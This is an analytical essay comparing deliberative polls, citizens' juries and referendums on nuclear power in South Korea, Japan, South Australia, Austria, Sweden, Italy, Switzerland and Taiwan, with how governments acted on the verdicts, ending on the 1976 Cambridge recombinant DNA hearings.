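Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction on the south-east coast. The work was already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects. Many people worried about earthquakes. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports that four active fault lines lie within 40 km of the site. An environmental group said the reactors could withstand earthquakes only up to magnitude 6.9, while the country's largest potential earthquake was 7.5.

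When Moon's plan met resistance, he appointed a nine-member committee to run a deliberative poll, and the government promised to follow the result. Construction stopped for three months in the meantime. The operator expected the pause alone to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

Much of what follows comes from 주, 이 and 박 (2019), *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구*, a Hanyang University evaluation that draws on the official survey report and a separate verification committee's findings. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of the population, and 20,006 people answered, half of those approached. The interviewers tried some numbers up to 14 times and paid each respondent 5,000 won (about $4). Between 5,000 and 6,000 respondents were open to joining the panel (the sources differ on the number). The organisers sorted them into 30 groups by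 sex, age and view of the reactors, then drew 500 people at random from these groups. Of those, 478 came to the orientation day and 471 stayed to the end.

The organisers sorted volunteers by opinion, so the panel began with roughly the same mix of views on the reactors as the 20,006. That deals with the most obvious danger of self-selection, but the verification committee found that people who wanted to take part differed from those who didn't in income, party and political leaning, all of which could affect how they responded to the arguments.

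The process lasted 33 days, from 13 September to 15 October 2017. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter, with the chapter order reversed in a random half of the copies. They could also watch 11 online lectures and put questions to experts. For the last three days they met in Cheonan, where four sessions covered the general case, safety and the environment, the economy, and final considerations. In each session, both sides gave presentations, participants talked in groups of nine or ten for an hour, and experts then answered one question from each group for each side. Many participants complained that an hour was too short, especially because they had to spend some of it agreeing on questions.

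Both sides thought the process was unfair. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that 12 of the 19 statements it had objected to in the opponents' chapter went to participants without a correction or a note. The opponents threatened to withdraw. They said that for decades the public had heard only the case for nuclear power, and that the state-owned operator and government-funded institutes were campaigning for construction.

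### What the 471 decided

In the final survey, 59.5% of participants chose to resume construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 rather than stop it. Asked about the country's long-run use of nuclear power, 53.2% chose to reduce it, 35.5% to maintain it and 9.7% to expand it, according to Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*.

The committee did not decide how large a lead would be decisive until September, when the process was under way and published opinion polls were close to a tie. It then ruled that a difference outside the margin of error would settle the matter, and calculated that margin as ±3.6 points. The plain formula for a random sample gives ±4.4, and the correction for small groups applied earlier to the imaginary reactor panel raises it to about ±6. The majority for finishing the reactors holds under all three margins. The majority for reducing nuclear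 power is less certain, since even the plain formula gives a range of roughly 49% to 58%.

Participants answered surveys by telephone, at the orientation, on arrival in Cheonan and at the end. The share without a view on the reactors fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. Supporters of construction led from the beginning, and their lead grew.

According to individual records, 161 of the 471 participants were undecided at the start. By the end, 81 of them wanted to resume construction and 73 to stop it. Among those who began with a view, 23 switched to resuming and 10 to stopping. These changes added about 34 people to the lead for resuming. The final count was 275 to 196, a lead of 79 (the official 59.5% is slightly higher than 275 out of 471 because the committee weighted the answers). More than half of the lead probably existed before anyone opened the sourcebook.

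Only 33 of the 310 people who started with a position (11%) switched sides, not far above the 8.1% in the ten-day retest described earlier, where nobody deliberated. Deliberation mainly led undecided people to take a side, and they split nearly equally between the two.

The deliberation did little to bring the sides together. At the end, 96.5% of participants agreed with the arguments for their own position and only 28.8% with those for the other side. Yet 95.8% of those who had wanted to stop construction said they would respect the result. The campaign against the reactors also accepted it, but repeated its complaint that the process had been unfair.

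### Who changed their minds, and why

Participants learned a good deal, and by the last survey 68.5% could answer at least six of eight factual questions about nuclear power and energy. But the verification committee found no connection between how much people had learned and whether they changed their minds, and it concluded that nobody could show that deliberation had caused the changes. It also found that progressives had moved in a progressive direction and conservatives in a conservative one.

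*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (Kim, Kim and Yim, 2020) offers a possible explanation. It uses the national data to predict who moved to "stop" and who moved to "resume". Education and political ideology helped predict both moves, and learning widened the political divide. If the same facts push progressives towards stopping and conservatives towards resuming, learning can change individual opinions a great deal and still appear to have little effect on average. This could make panels less likely to agree with each other, because a panel with a few more conservatives would start closer to "resume" and also move further towards it.

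*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* (2023) examined which parts of the process were associated with a change of mind. People who found the process more useful were more likely to have switched, and the small-group discussions mattered most. Deliberation as a whole did not favour either side, but televised debates favoured stopping construction and debates between experts favoured resuming it.

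This suggests that a panel with more television and fewer experts might have voted differently, but the evidence is only a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned participants to watch one kind of debate. People who had come to support the reactors may also have remembered the engineers as especially helpful. The televised debates can't have influenced most participants much, as they rated them below 5 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.8 for the expert presentations in Cheonan.

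The order of the arguments may also have mattered. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, examined what participants wrote when the final survey asked which measures should follow each decision. Participants mentioned local residents, companies and land 189 times, behind only nuclear power and renewable energy. This surprised the researchers, because they found little about relocating and compensating residents in the learning materials, only about five seconds in one online lecture. But just before the final survey, a speaker against the reactors had given a presentation that described the residents' suffering at length.

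Kim and Yim conclude that participants were deeply influenced by recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard last. The speech probably prompted many of the answers, but it is harder to say whether that was bias, since people ought to respond to a relevant consideration they hear for the first time. The study also has no earlier answers to the same question for comparison. It concerns compensation, not the vote on the reactors, where any votes the speech won went to the losing side.

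### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's government held its poll on 4 and 5 August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. It wanted advice on how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030. The organisers' report, *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査 調査報告書* (2012), describes a telephone survey of 6,849 people, of whom 285 completed a weekend of discussion in Tokyo. Participants rated three scenarios separately from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table shows the share who gave each a 6 or more.

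| Scenario for 2030 | Telephone survey | On arrival | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear power | 60.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| About 15% of electricity | 47.7% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| About 20–25% of electricity | 29.8% | 24.2% | 23.9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because participants could favour several scenarios. If they could have chosen only one, support for abolition might have looked weaker or stronger, depending on how those who favoured both abolition and the 15% scenario would have voted.

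As in South Korea, people without a firm view were the most likely to move, but in Japan they moved mostly towards abolition. Over the three surveys, 18 people went from favouring abolition to opposing it and 18 went the other way, but of the 60 who started at the midpoint of the scale, 33 ended up in favour of abolition and 12 against. In both countries, the face-to-face meetings also mattered more than the weeks of reading. Average support for abolition in Japan was 6.9 both before and after participants read the briefing, and rose to 7.3 over the weekend. In South Korea, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, found that about 130 people were still undecided when they arrived in Cheonan, and that three days later only about 13 were. Some of the 130 may have put off deciding until they had to.

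The Japanese panel was a less representative sample. Two-thirds of its members were men, compared with 47% of those who answered the telephone survey, and men and women differed more on abolition than on the other scenarios. Before support for abolition rose over the weekend, it was already higher among participants (60%) than among all survey respondents (54%).

Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, compares the two polls and finds the Japanese one worse because its participants were far less representative, interested parties had no part in running it, and the government was much less committed to the result. These differences are good reason to trust the South Korean figures more. They don't explain why support for abolition rose, because an unrepresentative sample can start with the wrong level of support and still shift in the direction a representative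 one would.

### South Australia's two juries

In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia build a store for other countries' nuclear waste to earn income for the state. The government convened two citizens' juries that year. The first, of about 50 people, met in June and July to choose the parts of the commission's long report that the public most needed to discuss. It gave no verdict on the store, and the second jury was not meant to check its work.

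A second jury of more than 300 people then met over six days in October and November to consider under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan. The wording made a conditional yes easy to give, but two-thirds of the jurors said they did not want the plan under any circumstances. In their report, they questioned the economic case, said they did not trust the government to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented.

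The first jury could therefore influence the second by deciding what mattered, but we can't learn from comparing them whether two juries with the same evidence would agree. To test that, the government could have split its 300 or more jurors into several independent panels, which is close to what Spada and Peixoto recommend.

### How much of the difference lies in the question

The Japanese and South Korean panels both favoured reducing nuclear power in the long run, so their verdicts were closer than the headlines suggested. Isozaki (2018) notes in *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* that Japanese media reported the South Korean vote as a rejection of Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power, although most participants wanted less nuclear power.

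It is impossible to tell how far the Japanese and South Korean participants agreed beyond that, because they chose from different options. All three Japanese scenarios, including the one for 20–25%, meant less nuclear power than before the accident, so participants who wanted to keep the old level or build more had no scenario to support. South Koreans could choose to maintain or expand nuclear power, and 45% did. But nobody asked them about abolition by a fixed date, so those who chose "reduce" may have wanted anything from a small cut to a complete phase-out.

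The South Korean panel also had to decide about two particular reactors that were already under construction, which gave it a reason to say yes that a general policy question would not have. Huang and colleagues report that the government submitted only units 5 and 6 to the panel and let work continue on others that were more than 90% complete. If the government had asked about reactors that were only planned, the same people might well have said no.

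Critics of the vote blame the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project because of money that can't be recovered. A reporter who supported the phase-out wrote in The Dissolve that the nuclear industry repeatedly appealed to this fallacy. That may be true, but there is also a sound argument for finishing a project one would not have started. Suppose a reactor costs 100 units to build and is worth 90 after allowing for the risk of an accident. It isn't worth starting, but once 28.8 units are spent, finishing it costs only another 71.2 and still brings 90. Someone who reasons this way would complete Shin-Kori 5 and 6 and oppose all later reactors, as the panel recommended.

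The same article credits a less flattering explanation to Ko Haksoo of Seoul National University. The committee asked about the two reactors and long-term policy in one questionnaire, which may have triggered extremeness aversion, the tendency to avoid the options at either end. Finishing the reactors while cutting back later gives something to each side. Isozaki instead thinks participants chose the combination for practical reasons: they put safety first but thought the country couldn't replace nuclear power immediately, and the undecided in particular looked for a realistic solution.

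The shifts in individual panelists' views don't fit either account very well. If the undecided had been drawn to one obvious compromise, or had agreed on what was realistic, most of them should have chosen "resume", but they split 81 to 73. The committee could have tested whether pairing the questions mattered by giving a random half of the panel only the question about the reactors.

Two critics quoted by 주 and colleagues objected to making participants choose between yes and no. One, a specialist in conflict, thought the organizers of such polls should ask how to proceed, not whether to. The other wanted participants to be able to attach conditions to their answer. The South Australian result shows that allowing conditions doesn't always soften a verdict, but that jury was considering a plan on which little work had been done and which the state could drop with little loss.

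### Accidents, trust and local stakes

Fukushima must explain part of the Japanese result. Sixteen months after the accident, the 6,849 people surveyed by telephone already leaned towards abolition by 54% to 15%, and two-thirds of them made safety their top priority. South Koreans voted six and a half years after the accident, and in another country. But timing explains where the panels started better than it explains how they moved. In Japan, support for abolition rose during the weekend of deliberation, when the accident was no more recent than it had been during the July telephone survey. South Australia had no reactors and no accident of its own, yet its jury was the most hostile of the three to the proposal before it.

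Deliberation itself does not seem to push people in one direction either. Support for nuclear power fell at the small event in Idaho, while the Democrats who deliberated about energy online in 2021 became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear plants.

Both Asian panels cared about safety more than anything else. The Japanese gave it an average importance of 9.3 out of 10 at the end, and the South Koreans 6.7 out of 7. Different priorities are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the different verdicts. The panels may have disagreed about how dangerous the reactors were, how much risk to accept, or both. It is unclear which, because nobody recorded what probability they gave to a severe accident. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for a study of tail risks, since a participant who rated safety 10 might have thought the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

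Trust could affect that unrecorded estimate, because most people can judge a reactor only through those who run it. Japanese participants rated the reliability of information from power companies at 2.0 out of 10 before the weekend event and 1.7 after it. They rated government information little higher, while their rating for citizens' groups rose from 4.9 to 5.3. Fishkin, who advised the organisers, reported that a growing concern for safety was the main reason for the shift to abolition. If people don't believe the operator, spending more time hearing that its reactors are safe may not reassure them.

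The South Australian jurors also cited distrust, so it is the most promising explanation for the two refusals. The comparison with South Korea is incomplete because the available results don't include a matching measure of trust in the operator there. They do show that South Korean opponents of nuclear power also distrusted the industry, and a quality scandal had damaged its reputation. Testing this explanation would require a panel in which organisers varied who presented the safety case but kept the facts the same.

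The specific circumstances of each decision, such as two South Korean reactors already being 28.8% complete, fit the verdicts better than broad national circumstances do. South Korea imports more than 90% of its energy, which is a reason to keep its reactors, but Japan also has few fuels of its own. Huang and colleagues also mention the threat from North Korea and national pride in South Korea's reactor exports, but Japan had a large reactor industry too.

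People's answers on nuclear waste can even reverse depending on what they stand to lose. In 2020 a South Korean committee asked residents near the Wolseong plant whether to expand its spent fuel storage. The journalist Moon Chaeseok reports in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* that 81.4% said yes, which allowed three reactors to keep running after March 2022. The plant supplied more than a fifth of the region's electricity. In South Australia, a refusal did not force any reactors to close.

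The Wolseong result depended on where the organisers drew the boundary. Moon also reports in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* that anti-nuclear groups called the result invalid because the organisers left out the citizens of neighbouring Ulsan. People just outside the boundary shared the danger of an accident but had less to gain from the plant. Even a panel that perfectly represents its chosen population can give an answer that would change if the population were larger.

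### What governments did with the verdicts

Moon accepted the South Korean panel's recommendation within days. Construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 resumed, and on 24 October 2017 the government published a roadmap to cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. The government planned no reactors beyond those already under way and shelved Shin-Hanul 3 and 4.

Huang and colleagues doubt that the panel had much power. They argue that the government chose the issue, the timetable and the interpretation, and that neither answer could have hurt it, since a vote to stop would have kept Moon's promise and a vote to resume let him break it with public approval. They mostly interviewed people involved in the dispute, including several anti-nuclear campaigners who had lost. But they have a point about interpretation, because Moon treated the 53.2% vote for reducing nuclear power as support for ending it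 altogether, a question the panel never answered. When professors and opposition politicians proposed a referendum on the phase-out in 2018, his government refused.

The phase-out ended with Moon's presidency. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, took office in 2022, abandoned it and revived Shin-Hanul 3 and 4. The panel's recommendation to reduce nuclear power was vulnerable because it needed the agreement of every later government. Its recommendation to finish two reactors was more durable, because construction soon went ahead and no later government had reason to tear down what had been built.

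The Japanese panel's verdict had an even shorter effect. In September 2012 the government announced that it would aim for no nuclear power in the 2030s, but the cabinet did not formally adopt the full strategy, and the governing party lost the election that December. The new government brought nuclear power back into its plans, and reactors began to restart in 2015. The energy plan of February 2025 sets a target of about 20% of electricity from nuclear power in 2040, near the level that only 24% of the panel had favoured for 2030.

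South Australia's refusal held, and by 2026 the state had built no store for foreign nuclear waste. The premier, Jay Weatherill, at first suggested a referendum, but he gave up the plan in 2017 after the opposition withdrew its support. The jury's verdict may have mattered less than the loss of cross-party support, although it probably contributed to that loss.

The debate in South Korea is now about new plants. A national electricity plan completed in February 2025 included two large reactors and one small one. The government of Lee Jae Myung, who became president that June, decided to consult the public before going ahead. It held two policy forums and commissioned a survey of 3,000 people, according to Asia Economy's *Climate Ministry to Decide on New Nuclear Plant Construction Next Month* (2026). This was much quicker than the 2017 process, and the people surveyed did not have to study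 or discuss anything.

Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026), an editorial in favour of construction, gives the results from January 2026. In Gallup Korea's half of the survey 69.5% said that the new reactors should definitely or preferably go ahead, and in Realmeter's half 61.9% did. Other recent surveys had asked about nuclear power in different words:

| Survey | Question | Answer |
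|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll, October 2017 | Reduce, maintain or expand? | 53% reduce, 36% maintain, 10% expand |
| Government energy agency, first half of 2025 | Should nuclear power expand? | 63% yes |
| The same survey | A plant where you live? | 50% in favour |
| Gallup Korea, October 2025 | Reduce, maintain or expand? | 32% reduce, 37% maintain, 14% expand |
| Government survey, January 2026 | Should the planned reactors go ahead? | 62–70% yes |

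Support for reduction seems to have fallen a long way since 2017, though the panel had deliberated and Gallup's respondents had not. Question wording makes at least as much difference as the eight years. In 2025, 63% wanted expansion in one survey and 14% in another, partly because people who want new reactors to replace old ones can honestly choose "maintain" when a survey offers it. A government could still cite whichever figure supported its policy.

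## Nuclear referendums and what became of their verdicts

A referendum has one question and one official count, so it leaves a government less room to choose a convenient figure than South Korea's surveys did. But governments can still ignore the result, reinterpret it or wait until people forget it. Austria, Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and Taiwan held referendums on nuclear power between 1978 and 2026. All but Austria have since turned back towards it.

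| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | What followed | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Open the finished Zwentendorf plant? | 64% | 50.5% no | Parliament banned nuclear power that December and put the ban in the constitution in 1999 | Ban in force |
| Sweden, March 1980 (advisory) | Choose among three plans for a phase-out | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Parliament set an end date of 2010, dropped it in 1997, and allowed replacement reactors in 2010 | Six reactors running, more planned |
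| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three provisions that supported the nuclear programme? | 65% | 72–81% yes | Governments closed the plants by 1990 | No reactors, but a new law prepares a return |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the rules that allowed new plants? | 55% | 94% yes | The programme ended | As above |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Limit reactors to 45 years of operation? | 45% | 54.2% no | Reactors kept running without fixed closing dates | Four reactors running |
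| Switzerland, May 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | Just over 42% | 58.2% yes | The ban took effect in 2018 | Parliament has voted to lift it; voters decide in February 2027 |
| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors? | 55% | 59.5% yes | The deadline lapsed, but the government let the licences expire | Last reactor closed in May 2025 |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Start the unfinished Lungmen plant? | 41% | 52.8% no | The plant stayed shut | Still shut |
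| Taiwan, August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant if the regulator finds it safe? | 30% | 74.2% yes, but too few votes to pass | No legal effect | The operator is preparing a restart |
| Taiwan, November 2026 | Abandon the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | 63% | 62% yes (preliminary) | No plant may restart without further approval | The cabinet has set three conditions |

### Why Austria's verdict held

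Austria's result was the closest in the table. The noes won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and some of the no votes had little to do with the reactor. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so his opponents had a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. Opinion remained unsettled after the vote. In 1980 about 421,000 people signed a petition to open the plant, and only 147,000 signed one to keep it shut. The Social Democrats tried to reopen the question in parliament in 1985 and failed. The plant has had no serious political prospects since the Chernobyl accident a year later.

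The size of a majority is a poor predictor of how long a verdict lasts. In Austria, 32% of eligible voters voted no, and the country has followed that result for 48 years. In Italy in 2011, 25.6 million people, about 51% of eligible voters, voted to repeal the nuclear rules, and parliament began writing new ones within 15 years.

The amount of work a verdict required of later governments is a better guide to whether it lasted. Austria only had to leave one plant, Zwentendorf, switched off. It lost the money spent on building the plant, but no electricity that anyone was using. Swedish voters chose to phase out reactors that were running or under construction, which by the 1990s supplied nearly half of the country's electricity. Each closure needed a government willing to give up some of that supply. Two reactors closed for political reasons, in 1999 and 2005, and their owners later shut four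 more, mainly because they were losing money.

Taiwan's 2018 vote shows that verdicts in favour of nuclear power can lapse in the same way. Voters repealed the 2025 legal deadline for closing the reactors, with 59.5% in favour, but the reactors could keep running only if the government extended their licences. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), the economics minister ruled out extensions and restarts in January 2019, two months after the vote, citing "strong public objection". The last reactor closed in May 2025, the year set by the repealed deadline.

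### Laws, prices and ballots

Repealing Austria's constitutional ban on nuclear power would take a two-thirds majority in parliament, which makes a reversal very difficult. But the ban was an ordinary law for its first 21 years, so it didn't survive the 1980s because of constitutional protection. By the time it was added to the constitution in 1999, hardly anyone in Austrian politics wanted nuclear power, and the amendment was probably more a result of that agreement than a cause of it.

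Italian referendums can only repeal laws, not write new ones. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* explains that the 1987 questions concerned the procedure for siting plants, payments to local authorities and the state electricity company's role in plants abroad. None of them required a reactor to close. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 2012, in a case about local public services, that parliament may legislate again on a subject but may not simply restore what voters have repealed. The court set no expiry date for this limit, so it is unclear how much has to change before parliament may restore a repealed law. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law the Senate passed in September 2026 favours small modular reactors over the large plants of the past. This probably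 makes the law easier to defend as something new.

Sweden's vote was only advisory, and its ballot made the result easy to reinterpret. The first two plans allowed 12 reactors to run until the country could do without them, and the second added public ownership. The third would have closed the six working reactors within ten years. No plan kept nuclear power indefinitely. As a result, 58% of voters voted for running 12 reactors, and 97% voted for plans that would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament then chose 2010 as the end date, which had not been on the ballot.

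Sweden's current government is making its nuclear policy harder to reverse. The state is becoming part-owner of a company that plans reactors at Ringhals, according to the government announcement *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (Regeringskansliet, 2026) describes an official inquiry's proposal to compensate plants that close because of political decisions. Under that proposal, a future government could still shut the reactors but would have to pay compensation.

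Politicians who want nuclear power back usually cite energy prices, war and the climate. Italy's government points to rising demand for electricity, climate targets and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In Taiwan, surging world fuel prices had added over US$2 billion to the state utility's gas costs by late August 2026, and business groups were pressing for restarts (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*). These pressures can only be part of the explanation, because Austria relied heavily on Russian gas and shares the European Union's climate targets, yet it kept its ban and in 2022 sued the European Commission for classing some nuclear investment as sustainable. High prices seem to have reopened the question mainly in countries with reactors to save or restart, or with an industry that wanted to build them. Italy, which has had no working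 reactor since 1990, is an exception.

### What the threshold did in Taiwan

A Taiwanese referendum passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes and come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. The four results look erratic as percentages of votes cast, but much less erratic as percentages of the electorate.

| Vote | Yes | No | Did not cast a valid vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, repeal the deadline | 30% | 20% | 50% |
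| 2021, start Lungmen | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| 2025, restart Maanshan | 22% | 8% | 71% |
| 2026, abandon the policy | 37% | 23% | 40% |

On three occasions, between 20% and 23% of the electorate voted against nuclear power. The share was lower in 2025, when opponents could defeat the restart proposal by staying at home. At a turnout of 29.5%, the proposal needed nearly 85% of the votes to reach the threshold, and it got 74%. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence of how many people opposed a restart.

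The yes vote varied more, partly because the 2018 and 2026 referendums were held on the same day as local elections, which brought out many people who would not have voted in a referendum alone. A 2025 change to the law allowed the two to share a date again, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). The questions also differed. Someone could consistently vote to keep old, safe reactors in 2018 and vote against opening an unfinished one in 2021. These totals are compatible with a public that hardly changed its mind in eight years, although, as with the deliberative polls, stable totals can hide many people changing their minds in opposite directions.

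### How far Fukushima moved opinion

Surveys differ greatly on how much the 2011 accident changed people's views. Shortly afterwards, WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current views on nuclear power and their views before the accident. Support fell from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. But the earlier figures depend on people's memories of their own opinions, which the accident may have distorted.

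Surveys from before the accident make a better baseline. Gallup questioned Americans in the first week of March 2011, days before the tsunami, and found 57% in favour of nuclear power. The figure was again 57% a year later, fell to 44% in 2016, when fuel was cheap, and was back to 61% by 2025. Cheap fuel may therefore have reduced American support for nuclear power more than Fukushima did. The psychologist Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys in Britain and Japan from before and after the accident. They also found that British attitudes held steady, while the Japanese lost trust in nuclear safety and its regulators.

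Surveys that question the same people more than once are rarer. The Swiss researchers Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 people five months before the accident and again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in its operators fell, but people who had trusted the operators most beforehand still tended to trust them most. A third survey, six months after the accident, reached 463 people, and the average change was still only moderate. Nearly everyone's opinion shifted a little, but people mostly kept their places relative to one another.

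In Germany, the economist Jan Goebel and colleagues found in a large household panel that concern about the environment rose after Fukushima, then fell again once the government had shut the oldest reactors and promised to close the rest. If people worried less because the government had removed the danger, the fall doesn't mean that their original worry was foolish or that they would welcome the reactors back.

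Japanese opinion took far longer to recover. In February 2023, during a sharp rise in energy prices, an Asahi Shimbun poll found 51% in favour of restarting idle reactors. It was the newspaper's first poll to find a majority in favour since the accident 12 years earlier. Swiss votes suggest a similar time scale. Support for phasing out nuclear power was 47.1% in a 1990 referendum, four years after Chernobyl. It was 33.7% in 2003, after 17 years without a large accident, and 45.8% in 2016, five years after Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the three proposals set different deadlines.

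### Passing fear or new evidence

Italians voted in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi had tried to avoid the vote by suspending the nuclear programme while keeping the option to resume it, and he said openly that opinion would be calmer in a year or two. The courts let the referendum go ahead with a reworded question. Berlusconi had an obvious interest in delay, but his argument has some support in research on probability neglect, which suggests that people who are picturing a disaster pay little attention to how likely it is. A vote held while people are picturing one might reflect a fear that most of them will not feel a year later.

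The reply is that an accident is also evidence. By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) with one accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Fukushima was the second to receive the top rating on the international scale. Someone who relied only on this record should have doubled their estimate, from 1 in 14,500 to 1 in 7,250 per reactor-year. For a country that plans to run five reactors for 30 years:

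- before Fukushima: 150 / 14,500 ≈ 1.0%
- after Fukushima: 150 / 7,250 ≈ 2.1%

A voter willing to accept a risk of up to 1.5% would have been right to change sides. Two accidents are very little evidence for an estimate, and an accident that began with a tsunami is weaker evidence about the risk in Switzerland than in Japan. But it would be strange to call a vote more considered because the voters had less information about accidents.

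By the same rough arithmetic, the estimated risk falls slowly as years pass without another accident. After about 20,000 reactor-years and no third accident on this scale, the estimate in 2026 is 1 in 10,000, still about 45% higher than before Fukushima. Voters who judged by this record would therefore be less worried than in 2011 but more worried than in 2010. If support for nuclear power has returned to its old level or passed it, either people now see greater benefits in it or they have forgotten part of what they learned.

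Votes during an energy crisis are open to the same objection as votes after an accident, because high bills can dominate people's thinking as a meltdown can. Taiwan voted in November 2026 amid soaring fuel costs, and few voters seem to have studied the matter. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), saw little discussion of the issue during the campaign and thought the opposition Kuomintang had used the referendum to bring out its supporters. Waiting for a neutral moment isn't much of a solution, because long periods without accidents may make people complacent.

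In 1990 Swiss voters rejected a nuclear phase-out but on the same day approved a ten-year ban on new plants, with 54.5% in favour. In 2003 they declined to extend the ban. Its time limit let them act on what they had learned from Chernobyl without making a permanent commitment, and vote again when the accident was no longer fresh in their minds.

In these few cases, how soon a vote followed an accident doesn't predict how long the verdict lasted. Austria voted before any of the three best-known accidents. Sweden voted a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States, and its verdict eroded. Italy first voted 18 months after Chernobyl, and it still has no reactors.

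### Changed minds and changed governments

A country can reverse a referendum even if its people have not changed their minds. Sweden's parliament dropped the phase-out without a second referendum. The parties behind the new policy have since won elections, and four of them agreed in November 2026 to keep a strong focus on nuclear power, according to Cunnane (2026) in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*. But people vote for a party for many reasons, so election results are weak evidence of what they think about reactors.

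Taiwan's government also acted before its voters did. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the state utility applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan and that the regulator had finished reviewing the plan by September. The opposition was already calling this a U-turn. The referendum followed two months later, and the cabinet replied that any restart would still require assured safety, a solution for the waste and "social consensus", a condition vague enough to justify almost any decision.

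In Italy, a survey in June 2026 found about 55% in favour of next-generation plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Part of the reversal may therefore come from a changed electorate. Anyone who voted in 1987 is now at least 57, and that age group makes up somewhat over 40% of Italian adults. If 80% of them were still opposed, about 80% of younger adults would have to be in favour for the total to reach 55%. That seems too high, so some older Italians have probably changed their minds too. Others may oppose the old reactors but favour new ones. Italy has not yet held a referendum on the new plants, though Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026) lists a possible referendum among the uncertainties facing the law.

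Switzerland will vote on 28 February 2027 on whether to lift its ban on new nuclear plants, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*. Parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026, and opponents collected 78,922 valid signatures against the law, well over the 50,000 needed to force a vote, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). The opponents' alliance argues in Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) that the public has already chosen renewable energy three times. In *AKW-Verbot aufheben?*, Müller (2026) urges the divided Centre party to remember that people are allowed to become wiser.

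Both arguments depend on Swiss voters having changed their minds, which will not be known until they vote in February. If they keep the ban, only parliament will have reversed its position. In a survey of 1,015 Swiss voters in spring 2026, 50% supported lifting the ban and 44% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*. The electricity industry's association paid for the survey. Urs Bieri of gfs.bern, the institute that ran it, saw the same even split as in the past. The energy law that 58.2% of voters accepted in 2017 also covered renewable energy subsidies and energy saving, so that result may have overstated support for a ban.

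## Lay panels and votes on genetic engineering

A yes-or-no ballot doesn't let people state the conditions on which they would accept a danger. In the winter of 1976–77, a few residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote such conditions for recombinant DNA research, which some scientists thought could start an epidemic. The city still enforces several of them.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

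The research involved recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms. Scientists often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and critics feared that an altered strain would escape and infect people. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, proposed safety rules, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on them. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and the city council held public hearings.

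The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, demanded a guarantee of zero risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose experiments were at stake, answered that the chance of producing a dangerous organism was "extraordinarily low" and compared the risk to crossing the street. Recordings in the Science History Institute's *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) show how two laymen responded. Vellucci noted that Nobel laureates disagreed and concluded that he had to side with the objectors. Councillor David Clem decided he could not evaluate the risk, so he looked at how scientists had written the guidelines. He objected that people with an interest in an activity should not also regulate it.

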